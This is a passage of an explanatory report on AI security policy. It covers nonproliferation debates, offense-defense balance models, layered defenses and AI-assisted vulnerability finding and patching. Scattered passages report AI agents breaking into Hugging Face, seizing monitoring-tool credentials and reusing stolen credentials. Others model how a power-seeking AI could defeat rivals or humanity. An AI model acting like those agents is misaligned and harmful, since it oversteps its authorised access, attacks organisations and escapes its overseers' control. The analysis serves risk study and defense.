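"AI as Normal Technology", an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, argues that restriction also creates weaknesses. If only a few companies are allowed to build powerful models, many products will depend on the same model and share its flaws. The essay compares this to the 2000s, when so many computers ran Microsoft Windows that a worm written for it could spread around the world. Fewer outside researchers would also be able to study the most capable models and find their problems.

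Kapoor and Narayanan are just as worried about the powers that governments would need. They describe three marks of what they call an extraordinary intervention:

- It is precautionary, so it restricts people because of harm that officials expect and not harm that has occurred.
- It puts the burden on people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as the developer of a model that a criminal misuses.
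- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration or executive order.

Kapoor and Narayanan think a measure needs a better justification the more of these marks it has and the more strongly it has them. A congressional ban on publishing expert virology models, for example, would have the first two marks but not the third. They consider export controls on chips a modest intervention and think voluntary testing before release could be useful.

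But they expect modest measures to grow. They estimate that publicly available AI is at most a few months behind the frontier. A government that wanted to maintain that gap for years would have to restrict open-weight models and probably also access to the companies' own services. It would need a licensing system and would have to keep tightening the rules as the technology got cheaper. They ask people who favor nonproliferation to say in advance where they would stop.

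Kapoor and Narayanan cite encryption as one precedent. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that it should always have a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released an encryption program. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid these restrictions, and encryption went on to make online banking and shopping possible. This history is a good warning about overreach, but the comparison has limits. Encryption mainly protects people, and the harm it allows comes from criminals hiding what they do. With a model that could guide a novice through making a pandemic virus, one mistake could kill millions of people. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that precaution is sometimes justified, and such a model seems to be one of the stronger cases for it.

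### Delay as a way to adapt

The two sides of this debate are closer than they seem. Toner reads Hendrycks and colleagues as wanting to restrict access indefinitely, and much of their paper gives that impression. But they also write that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution" and that it gives governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. Toner wants some delay for much the same reason, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that short restrictions can give defenders time to prepare. Toner also reports that when she presses people who call for nonproliferation, many turn out to want something like a delay of a year or two in open releases.

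So delay may make adaptation possible, at least for slow upgrades. The water company needs three years to upgrade, and keeping a new tool from attackers for an extra year would protect it for a third of that time. The case for delay is strongest where the defense takes long to build and a single attack could be catastrophic. It is weaker where defenders need the same models to find and fix their own weaknesses, because an overly broad restriction will slow them down too.

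Governments and other organizations may not use the extra time to prepare. Building resilience requires action from thousands of organizations, many of them short of money, whereas chip controls require it from only a few government agencies and companies. Governments have also been slow to fund resilience. If a government delays the spread of a dangerous skill by a year but doesn't prepare, it will only postpone the disaster by a year. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that governments will restrict AI instead of investing in resilience. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that growing concern about AI, and the wealth it creates, will make governments more willing to invest. Neither side has much evidence about how governments would behave under this pressure.

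### If progress outruns adaptation

The AI Futures Project, the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has a more basic objection. They expect AI systems to begin rapidly improving themselves in the next 2 to 10 years, as they explain in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay. They think models would soon afterward be able to overwhelm defenses designed for today's AI.

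Much of the dispute concerns how quickly people adopt new technology. Narayanan and Kapoor say that organizations are cautious when mistakes could have serious consequences. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, and one hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. The forecasters answer that the pace of adoption depends on the most eager users, not the most careful ones. They cite a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, and another in which the share of lawyers using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. These figures can overstate how much AI is used, because they include people who use it only occasionally. In another survey, 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

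Both sides may be right about different groups. AI companies can use a new model in their own research the day it is ready, while a hospital may take years to approve it. Slow adoption is reassuring about sudden mass unemployment, but much less so about cyberattacks. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in their 2026 essay that an attacker does not have to wait for a slow organization to adopt anything. Their confidence about misuse therefore has to rest on their view that many AI skills help defenders at least as much as attackers.

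If automated research made AI progress ten times faster, and the warning time and the open-weight lag shrank in proportion, our 12-month buffer would last about five weeks. AI might speed up the design of new control computers for the water company, but someone would still have to make, install and test them without cutting off the water. Such a short buffer would be of little use for anything that involves replacing equipment.

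Even so, the AI Futures Project would rather regulate the leading AI companies, or have countries agree to slow down together, than concentrate on keeping AI away from terrorists. Its forecasters expect those companies' own models to become dangerous well before open ones do. They also doubt that spreading AI widely makes a society better at responding to surprises. They compare it to cutting off a terrorist group's money, which they suggest is easier for a government when it deals with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies.

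In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote that it is hard to find a middle ground between the two views. There has been some movement since. In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues announced a research organization that will gather evidence on questions including whether AI can rapidly improve itself. They still expect people and institutions to set the pace of change.

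Toner shares some of the forecasters' doubts. If several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic upheaval and international conflict, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances." She still thinks using the buffers well is a better plan than restricting access. But she offers this plan only for misuse, not for the risk that AI systems themselves take over. People have often adapted to criminals using new tools, but they have no experience with machines more capable than themselves. For dangers at the frontier, she is more open to the controls that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, because very large computing clusters are easier to track than laptops.

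The buffer also fails against rogue AI for a practical reason. It depends on a gap between the first model with a dangerous skill and the models that attackers can get, and there is no gap when the first model is itself the attacker. OpenAI had not yet released the model that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face, so Hugging Face's defenders had never had a chance to study it.

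## When do defenders have the advantage?

Extra time to prepare helps little if a defense costs a hundred times more than the attack it prevents. Researchers call the cost of a successful attack relative to the cost of preventing it the offense-defense balance. The idea comes from the study of war. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defines the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker must spend $3 million to defeat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3:1 and favors defense. If the attacker needs only $500,000, the balance is 1:2 and favors offense.

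At a balance of 3:1, an attacker must spend $3 to overcome each $1 of defense, so a defender who spends $1 million would still lose to an attacker with $5 million. Defenders may also have to protect many places. If 1,000 hospitals each spend $1 million on security, they spend $1 billion in total, but an attacker with $3 million can still break into any one of them.

### A separate balance for each attack

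An essay on the blog The Course Correct describes a hypothetical country invading a mountainous neighbor. Seizing half of the neighbor's land might cost three times as much as defending it. Seizing all of it might cost only as much as the defense, because the neighbor's small population would have to spread out to defend the whole country. Against a third country that is flat and exposed, the same invader might need to spend only half as much as the defender.

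In computer security, too, whether AI favors defenders depends on the attack, the target and the people on each side. Stealing one patient's record is easier than closing a hospital for a month, and a small clinic with old software is an easier target than a bank.

The balance also depends on how much both sides spend. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows why an attacker who needs $3 million to defeat a $1 million defense might not defeat a $2 million defense with $6 million. Half a border wall is nearly useless if invaders can walk around it, so the second half adds far more protection than the first. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, apparently in part because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap when it invaded in 1940. France might have fared better if both countries had spent twice as much.

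### What happens when both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the same reasoning to flaws in software. Suppose that a program has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker can then expect to have this many usable flaws:

S = A × (N − D) / N

If the program has 100 flaws and both sides find the same number, the results are:

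| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 25 | 19 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 75 | 19 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When an attacker and a defender start searching the same software for flaws, they mostly find different ones, so extra effort on both sides helps the attacker. Once the defender has found more than half of the flaws, further effort on both sides leaves the attacker fewer to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. Better AI tools for finding flaws could therefore make software less safe for a while and much safer later.

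Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, described the end point of this process in a 2024 podcast interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours. If everyone had a perfect tool for finding bugs, he said, programmers would run it before releasing their code, and attackers would have no bugs left to find.

The model leaves out that attackers and defenders with similar AI tools will tend to find the same flaws, which helps defenders because they can fix them. But it also assumes that no new flaws appear. In reality, defenders have to find flaws faster than programmers introduce them, and AI is likely to give them more code to check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open how to shift the balance toward safety, since attackers can also use tools built to help defenders find flaws.

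After defenders find a flaw, they also have to fix it and get the fix to users. That can take months, according to *Offense / Defense balance in AI safety*, a page by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies the scaling result to organizations that are slow to adopt new defenses. A small water company could remain exposed long after the maker of its software had found and fixed nearly every flaw.

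*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) treats the discovery and repair of flaws as separate rates. In its model, attacking stops being worthwhile once the product of these rates reaches a certain threshold. A defender who finds flaws ten times faster but repairs them ten times more slowly is no closer to that threshold. A defender who reaches it still relies on attackers to judge their own interests correctly. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face even though doing so did not improve their scores.

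More investment by both sides does not always end up favoring the defender. The defender has to be able to cover every route an attacker could take, which may be impossible. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and hits it 80% of the time, about two missiles get through when the enemy fires 10, and about 200 get through when it fires 1,000. Garfinkel and Dafoe think missile defense probably works like this however much both sides spend. Defending against drones with other drones may be different, because defensive drones could hover and fill the airspace around a target. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest studying attacks with pathogens but do not analyze them.

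Attackers also adapt to defenses. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models an attacker who can use AI both to strengthen attacks and to weaken the defender's tools. The more a defender relies on a tool, the more an attacker gains by learning to evade it. For example, if a company depends on an AI filter to catch scam emails, criminals have good reason to practice fooling that filter. The defender may still have the advantage, but each extra dollar spent on defense will probably buy less protection than it would against an attacker who never changed tactics.

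### A race between attack and defense

Attack and defense also take time, and a cheap defense is no help if it arrives too late. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make time the basis of their model in a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem. They ask whether a single superintelligent AI would defeat all its rivals or whether several would survive. In the simplest version there are two power-seeking AI systems, and the one that develops first attacks the other. Its attack succeeds if:

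attack time < lag + defense time

Attack time is how long the leading system needs to plan and carry out its attack. Defense time is how long the other system needs to prepare its defense, and the lag is how far behind it starts. If the attack takes 30 days, the defense takes 20 and the lag is 15, the defense will be ready on day 35, five days too late, even though it takes less time than the attack. If the lag is 5 days, the defense will be ready on day 25 and the attack will fail.

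Nobody knows the real values, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also work with probabilities. In their illustrative examples, the defense time is 3 days. The leader is almost certain to win if the average lag is 60 days and the attack time is 6, but its chance of winning is about 0.3% if the lag is 15 days and the attack time is 30. They tentatively think the leader is likely to have the advantage, partly because attackers seem to do better in cybersecurity when both sides have invested little.

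In the model, limits on computing power can help the defender even if they slow attack and defense by the same proportion, because the lag stays the same. Suppose an attack takes 100 days, a defense takes 50 and the lag is 51. The defense is ready after 101 days, so the attacker wins by one day. If a shortage of computing power makes both attack and defense take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 days but the defense is ready after 126. Developers could also shorten the defense time by fixing weaknesses before release.

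Adding more AI systems makes total victory harder. An attacker must win a separate race against every rival and divide its resources among them. It may also be unsure whether it is in the lead. If another system might strike first, preparing a defense becomes more attractive than attacking. Differences in the systems' designs also help, because one method of attack is then less likely to work against all of them.

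Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people would probably be safer with many such systems than with one. Suppose each system has a 10% chance of being aligned. If a single system defeats the rest, there is a 90% chance that the winner is not aligned. If a large number survive, about a tenth of them should be on humanity's side. But this assumes the systems differ enough that their chances of alignment are independent. If developers all use similar training methods, nearly all the systems could have the same defect.

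They also acknowledge that fighting between AI systems could harm people, and that having more projects makes it harder to agree never to build such systems and harder to detect and disable them. Buterin doubts that a balance among many AIs would last. Their relative power would stay the same if they all grew exponentially at the same rate, but if growth were faster than exponential, a small lead would keep widening until one system could overpower the others.

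The model is least helpful for conflict between AI and people. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that humans do not have a lag in the same sense, and that an attempt to disempower humanity would probably look more like a conventional war. Their model also has only one round, in which the leader wants to disable every rival for good, whereas a rogue AI that wants to shut down one hospital needs to win only one race. Having many AI systems may make it harder for one to take over the world, but it also increases the number that might attack somebody.

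### One attempt and a hundred

Suppose that a defense stops each attempted attack with probability q, and that the outcome of one attempt does not affect the others. The chance that it stops all n attempts is:

q^n

In the earlier example of a 99% safeguard facing 100 attempts, the chance of stopping them all is about 37%. Several weaker layers can do better. If three independent layers each stop 90% of attempts, each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) of getting past all three. The chance of stopping all 100 attempts is then 0.999^100, or about 90%.

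But the layers may not be independent. An administrator's password might turn off all three, for example. During the July attack, OpenAI's agents gained access to credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool. If c is the chance that a shared failure defeats every layer at once, the chance that an attempt succeeds is:

c + (1 − c) × 0.1³

*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) uses a similar formula for pairs of safety systems in a study of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. If c is 1%, each attempt has about a 1.1% chance of success, and the chance of stopping all 100 attempts falls from 90% to 33%.

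| Attempts | One layer that stops 99% | Three independent layers that each stop 90% | The same three layers with a 1% shared failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 90% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 33% |
| 1,000 | less than 0.01% | 37% | less than 0.01% |

Adding a fourth layer that stopped 90% of attempts would raise the 33% only to 36%, while halving the chance of a shared failure would raise it to 55%. Defenders who already have several layers should therefore look for what those layers have in common before adding another.

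Several protections may also fail together if engineers design them around the same mistaken assumption about how severe an accident could be. In September 2008, an electrical fault at the Large Hadron Collider released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel. The gas escaped much faster than in the worst case an earlier risk analysis had considered credible.

Nobody has a good estimate of c for defenses against AI, but there are reasons to worry that it is high. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven techniques for aligning AI with seven ways they could fail. It tentatively concludes that many of the techniques could fail for the same reasons, though it finds some variety in how they fail. The analysis is theoretical.

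Software provides more direct evidence. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve AI models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have by chance. A majority vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the failures had been independent. A company that uses AI to write its software, test it and watch for intruders may have fewer independent layers of defense than it thinks.

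The 37% figure assumes that each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success. But "99% reliable" could also mean that there is a 1% chance the defense contains a fatal hole, and that it is otherwise perfect. It would then have a 99% chance of stopping all 100 attempts, though if the hole existed, every attempt would succeed.

Real attempts also affect one another. Attackers learn from failure, and defenders learn from attacks on other people. In the worst case Bono considers, defenders share none of this knowledge, and the protection of each target shrinks toward zero as the number of targets grows. But he found that if defenders can use what they learn at one target to detect attacks on all the others, an attacker gains nothing from having more targets.

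### When attempts keep coming

These calculations matter most if rogue systems keep appearing, which could happen if development stays fast and unregulated. A 99% reliable defense is reassuring against a single dangerous AI. But with 20 serious attempts a year, it would have an 82% chance of stopping them all in the first year, a 37% chance over five years, and a 13% chance over ten.

No defense with a fixed failure rate can hold forever, so defenders have to keep improving. If they halve the failure rate every year and attempts stay at 20 a year, they have about a 67% chance of never suffering a successful attack. But if the number of attempts doubles every year, the two changes cancel out and the risk stays at roughly 18% a year.

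So far the calculation treats every successful attack as equally bad. That makes sense for human extinction or a permanent loss of control, because neither can be reversed, but less sense for an attack that diverts ambulances for two hours. A 99% defense lets through an average of one attempt in 100, which a society can tolerate if the damage is small.

Suppose containment and recovery keep 95% of successful attacks from becoming catastrophes. The chance that an attempt leads to catastrophe then falls from 1% to 0.05%, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe over 100 attempts rises from 37% to 95%. Over 1,000 attempts, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is only 61%. This is a strong argument for investing in recovery even when prevention works well.

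The benefit is smaller if the next attack succeeds before people have recovered from the last one. An attacker may also use one success to prepare another, as Claude Mythos 5 did with stolen credentials in one of the Anthropic incidents. A rogue AI that gained money or computing power from each success could launch more attacks and make them harder to stop.

### Strength in one area, weakness in another

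A society could have excellent computer security and still be unable to stop an engineered disease. In the 80,000 Hours interview, host Rob Wiblin suggested that defense might be harder against disease because programmers can rewrite code to remove a weakness, but nobody can do the same for the human body. Buterin replied that defenses outside the body, such as cleaner indoor air, could partly compensate.

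Wiblin also asked Buterin about an objection from the computer scientist Wei Dai. AI will probably speed up research in many fields, and a single field that strongly favors attackers could be enough to cause human extinction, so defenders would have to be lucky in every field. Buterin answered that strength in one area can compensate for weakness in another. Cannons made castles much less useful, he said, but it is not clear that warfare as a whole favors attackers more now than 1,000 years ago.

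Whether this works depends on the route an attack has to take. Suppose a rogue AI must break into a laboratory's computers before it can order dangerous DNA. If computer security stops 90% of attempts and the DNA supplier catches half of the rest, only 5% succeed. But if a human terrorist can place the order himself, computer security doesn't stop him, and half of his attempts succeed. Buterin is therefore right that better cybersecurity would make many AI disasters less likely, but it cannot make up for weak biological defenses when an attacker doesn't need to break into computers.

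General preparations for recovery can help in more cases. Buterin notes that most deaths in a serious nuclear war would probably come from the collapse of supply chains, not from the explosions or radiation. Local supplies of food and electricity would save lives after many kinds of disaster, though they would help less against a disease that killed most of the people it infected.

Strengthening one defense can also move the danger elsewhere. In another example from The Course Correct, a country builds impenetrable walls along its borders. Its neighbor had held back from using biological weapons because it feared the disease would spread to its own people, and the walls remove that fear. Bono similarly argues that if one company improves its security, an attacker may choose another target, so the company's spending protects it without making the economy much safer.

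A shift toward defense could make things worse if it is too small. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a strong advantage and worst when offense has a moderate advantage rather than a large one. When offense has a moderate advantage, states have to spend heavily to deter attacks, and any wars are large. When its advantage is larger, war is more likely but tends to be shorter and cheaper. This result may not apply to terrorists or rogue AI, which do not necessarily suffer from a long conflict as states do.

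PauseAI objects more generally that a superintelligent AI might invent weapons nobody has imagined, and that people cannprepare a specific defense against something unknown. It concludes that developers should not build such systems. Buterin still wants to speed up defensive technology, but he does not rule out slowing down particular fields. He thinks defenders might be fairly safe once technology has matured. He is less sure about the years before then, when a sudden advance could help attackers before defenders catch up.

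## What protects computer systems against AI-assisted attack?

Attackers and defenders both already use AI in computer security, so there is more evidence about it than about most other defenses. Much of the work concerns flaws in software: mistakes that let an outsider do something the programmers never intended, such as read other people's files. Removing a flaw takes several steps:

1. Discovery: someone notices the mistake.
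2. Checking: someone confirms that it is real and judges how much damage it could do.
3. Reporting: the finder tells the people who maintain the software, usually in private.
4. Repair: the maintainers write and test a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw.
5. Release: they publish the patch.
6. Installation: every organization that runs the software puts the patch on its own computers.

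An attacker only needs to find a flaw, write an exploit (code that takes advantage of it) and find a computer that still has the flaw. He can skip looking for a flaw by waiting for step 5, because comparing the old code with the new shows where the mistake was. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) mentions a Google report that hackers now use language models to study patches in this way.

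AI helps both attackers and defenders find security flaws faster. It also speeds up the writing of exploits, which mainly helps attackers, although defenders use exploits to check that a flaw is real. AI can write patches too, with mixed results. It helps least with installing them, which in a hospital, for example, depends on when a system can be switched off and whether anyone is free to do the work.

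Two flaws in the programming language PHP show how little time defenders may have to install patches. The flaws let a stranger run code on a web server without logging in. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they affected about 70% of websites, and OpenAI says that AI found them before attackers did. The PHP project released patches on October 21, 2026. *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) reports that governments and companies around the world took websites offline that day. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, switched off some supporting services until it could patch them safely, according to *PHP Patches Two Critical Flaws Found Through AI-Assisted Research* (EconoTimes, 2026). *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* (Jones, 2026) reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and outside researchers had confirmed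 successful attacks by October 27. Finding the flaws first gave defenders a head start, but an organization that took a week to install the patches had probably lost it.

### What AI could repair in 2025

The AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by the US military's research agency DARPA, gives a baseline for how well AI can find and repair software flaws. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on widely used open-source software. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the 63 flaws the organizers had planted (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% found and 25% patched in the semifinal a year earlier. Each competition task cost about $152 on average, and the teams took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch.

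These figures pool the results of all seven systems, and the organizers supplied ready-made ways of feeding test inputs into each program. Many of the planted flaws were also easy enough to find without AI. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same software, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until something makes it crash. It found 34 of the 63 flaws. The competitors' systems found 22 that the fuzzer missed, often because reaching the flaw required an input in a complicated format that random changes would almost never produce. By Zhang and colleagues' count, the teams also found 25 real flaws that nobody had planted, and patched 12.

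Repair was harder to judge. Zhang and colleagues gave two AI repair tools the planted flaws along with inputs that triggered them. They then had people read the patches that had passed every automatic test, and 20 of one tool's 53 patches were wrong, as were 26 of the other's 57. Some patches hid the symptom without fixing the cause. For example, a tool might cap the number of repetitions when a program got stuck in an endless loop. Others stopped the crash but slightly changed what the program did. The competitors mostly did better. About 84% of the winning team's patches were correct, but for two other teams the share was below a third.

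Both repair tools used a model from early 2025, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes. But tests can still miss a mistake, so someone has to review each patch. A maintainer who installs a bad patch may stop looking for the flaw it was meant to fix.

### Project Glasswing

By April 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it considered too dangerous to release because of its hacking ability. *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a program in which Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders instead. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

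Mythos Preview's early finds included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Mythos Preview also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

In a May 22 update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, meaning ones of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, where it could count what happened at each step:

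| Serious flaws in open-source projects, May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws that Mythos Preview rated as serious | 6,202 |
| Of these, flaws that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Checked flaws that were real | 1,587 |
| Checked flaws that people also rated as serious | 1,094 |
| Serious flaws reported to maintainers, some of them unchecked | 530 |
| Reported flaws with a patch | 75 |

Only 14% of the reported flaws had a patch. This figure is early, since maintainers normally have 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes it, and Anthropic thinks it missed some of the patches. But some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they could not keep up. Many are volunteers, and they were already getting large numbers of poor AI-written reports from other people. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Companies fixing their own code were much faster, and used another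 Claude model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The shortage of people to check and repair open-source software therefore seems to slow patching more than the difficulty of the repairs does.

Anthropic sells these models and chose which results to publish, so outside evidence matters. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits. On this combined measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, though the margin of error runs from 3 to 13 months. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks, work that would take human professionals days. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks.

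Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding flaws. Reports of serious flaws from 21 notable organizations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But the organizations were also spending far more on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools.

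Epoch AI concluded that the model may still save people time by raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. But false alarm rates vary. In Anthropic's open-source scan, about 9% of the checked flaws were not real. The security company Palo Alto Networks initially saw a false alarm rate of about 30% with Mythos and two other models, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026).

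In June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organizations, including some in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company also wanted to shift its help from finding flaws to fixing them. Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. It was thus trying to use an adaptation buffer, and the program probably did make widely used software safer. But Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations and developers would need such tools, and by June the program had reached about 200.

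### Fast attackers and slow hospitals

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan think defenders have managed a similar change before. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point out that fuzzers and similar tools have been finding flaws for years on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download these tools, including criminals, but they came to be used mainly for defense, partly because organizations that wanted better security paid for much of their development. Developers could also use the tools more effectively than outsiders because they had better access to the software.

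The AI Cyber Challenge partly supports this argument, since an ordinary fuzzer found more than half of the planted flaws. But a fuzzer only produces a crash, which a skilled person then has to turn into an attack. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview's clearest advance was in writing these exploits. The new models might therefore remove the shortage of skilled attackers, which persisted despite fuzzers.

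The precedent also mostly concerns people who write software. Hospitals, schools and water companies largely run software that other people wrote, so a patch protects them only once they install it. If attackers have an exploit before then, the organization is exposed, like the water company whose upgrade took longer than its buffer.

Nobody has precise figures for how long either side takes. Semiconductor Engineering's *AIxCC 2025* gives a median of 35 days to fix a critical flaw in a web application and an average of 252 days across all flaws, against about 5 days for attackers to exploit one. Built In's *The Conversation About Claude Mythos Misses a Bigger Risk* puts the attackers' average at 12 hours by April 2026. These are trade press figures that may not measure the same thing, but they show who loses most when attackers speed up:

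| Patch installed after | Exposed time if an exploit takes 5 days | Exposed time if an exploit takes 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | None | 2.5 days |
| 35 days | 30 days | 34.5 days |
| 252 days | 247 days | 251.5 days |

Organizations that install patches within three days used to be safe but no longer are. Little has changed for slower organizations, because they were already exposed most of the time.

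Organizations that patch slowly have more to fear from the number of flaws. Suppose a hospital receives 10 serious patches a year and is exposed for 30 days each time. On an average day it has 0.8 flaws that attackers know how to use (10 × 30 / 365). If the number of patches rises by 262%, as it did for the organizations that Epoch AI tracked, the hospital has about three such flaws on an average day. This overstates the danger somewhat, because attackers ignore many flaws and cannot reach every computer. Publishing flaws gives far more people the chance to use them, so faster discovery can leave slow organizations worse off for a time, even though the flaws already existed and a spy agency might have been using some of them.

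In late April 2026, a group called ShinyHunters broke into Canvas, an online learning platform, through a known flaw and exposed 8,800 educational organizations to data theft. Built In reports that the same attackers used the flaw again eight days later because it still wasn't fixed. Most schools could have done little about it because the company behind Canvas runs the service for them.

Kapoor and Narayanan accept much of this. They write that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies "will be at real risk," and they want to give them AI-assisted security testing as well. They also recall that in the internet's early years, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. That precedent suggests that software makers will eventually cope, but it is less reassuring for a small hospital in the meantime. A hospital technician may have to take the medication system offline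 to fix it, which is far more disruptive than spending an afternoon fixing a website.

Some protections help even when a patch is not installed in time. Anthropic recommends safer default settings, a second proof of identity at login, and detailed logs that help staff notice an intruder. It also asks software makers to make updates as easy as possible to install. For organizations that lack the staff for even these measures, outside help may matter more than better AI, and the OpenAI Foundation intends to focus on them, according to Zaremba in *Resilience in the age of AI*.

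### When the repair causes the outage

Installing every patch immediately has its own dangers. Between November 11 and 17, 2026, failures at several large organizations disrupted email, flights and banking, and many people suspected a connection. Grantham-Philips and colleagues collected the explanations that the organizations and officials had given:

| Date | Organization | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
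| November 11 | Microsoft | A hidden defect in a network fix, which led to a failure during a server upgrade |
| November 13 | Federal Aviation Administration | A malfunction in its network |
| November 16 | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug that affected internal hardware |
| November 17 | Apple | An internal update |
| November 17 | National Security Agency | Maintenance, which the director of national intelligence linked to PHP patches |

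The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them. Microsoft said AI did not cause its failure.

Only the National Security Agency's outage has an official link to security patching. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems had not come back up as expected after patching in response to October's PHP alert. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the agency's internal network for classified messages had problems for three days. OpenAI's technology had found the two PHP flaws behind the alert. However, an earlier article, *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026), reports that nobody had established whether AI had found the flaw that led to the agency's maintenance. If AI did find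 it, the outage was a side effect of a successful defense.

The aviation failure began in El Dorado, Arkansas, when a router started flooding the network with data while a contractor was replacing an old copper connection with fiber. *FAA must rethink when upgrades are made after nationwide ground stop* (Silverman, 2026) reports that crews had done similar work thousands of times without trouble. They did it in the daytime because managers considered the risk low. The FAA grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours, and airlines canceled about 12,462 flights, though not all because of the stoppage. Investigators had not identified the root cause by November 15.

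Small risks add up over many patches, as they do over many attacks. If each patch has a 1% chance of breaking something important, the chance of at least one such failure in a year is about 10% with 10 patches and 30% with 36. The true rate probably differs for every organization, but finding more flaws will mean more patches and more chances to get one wrong. Palo Alto Networks put over five times as many patches as usual into one release in May.

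A hospital that tests a patch for two weeks before installing it may therefore be making a reasonable choice. It can reduce both risks by trying the patch on a few unimportant computers first and keeping a way to return to the old version. If criminals are already exploiting the flaw, it may be safer to disconnect the system from the internet while the tests run, as Wikimedia did with some of its services.

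### Software that needs fewer patches

A more lasting solution would be software with fewer flaws, or with flaws that do less damage. Many serious flaws occur when a program writes beyond the memory it is supposed to use, which can let an attacker replace the program's instructions with their own. C, which programmers still use for operating systems, does not prevent this, but memory-safe languages such as Rust and Java largely do. Anthropic lists rewriting old programs in such languages among the uses of Mythos Preview, and AI could make this affordable for programs that nobody would have paid people to rewrite.

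Memory safety doesn't prevent mistakes in logic. Of the 63 flaws planted in the AI Cyber Challenge, 23 were in programs written in Java, which is a memory-safe language. One kind of flaw lets an attacker use a specially written file name to reach folders that should be off limits, even though the program uses its memory correctly. Code rewritten in a memory-safe language may also pass its tests but behave differently in some case nobody tested, a problem Zhang and colleagues saw in AI-written patches.

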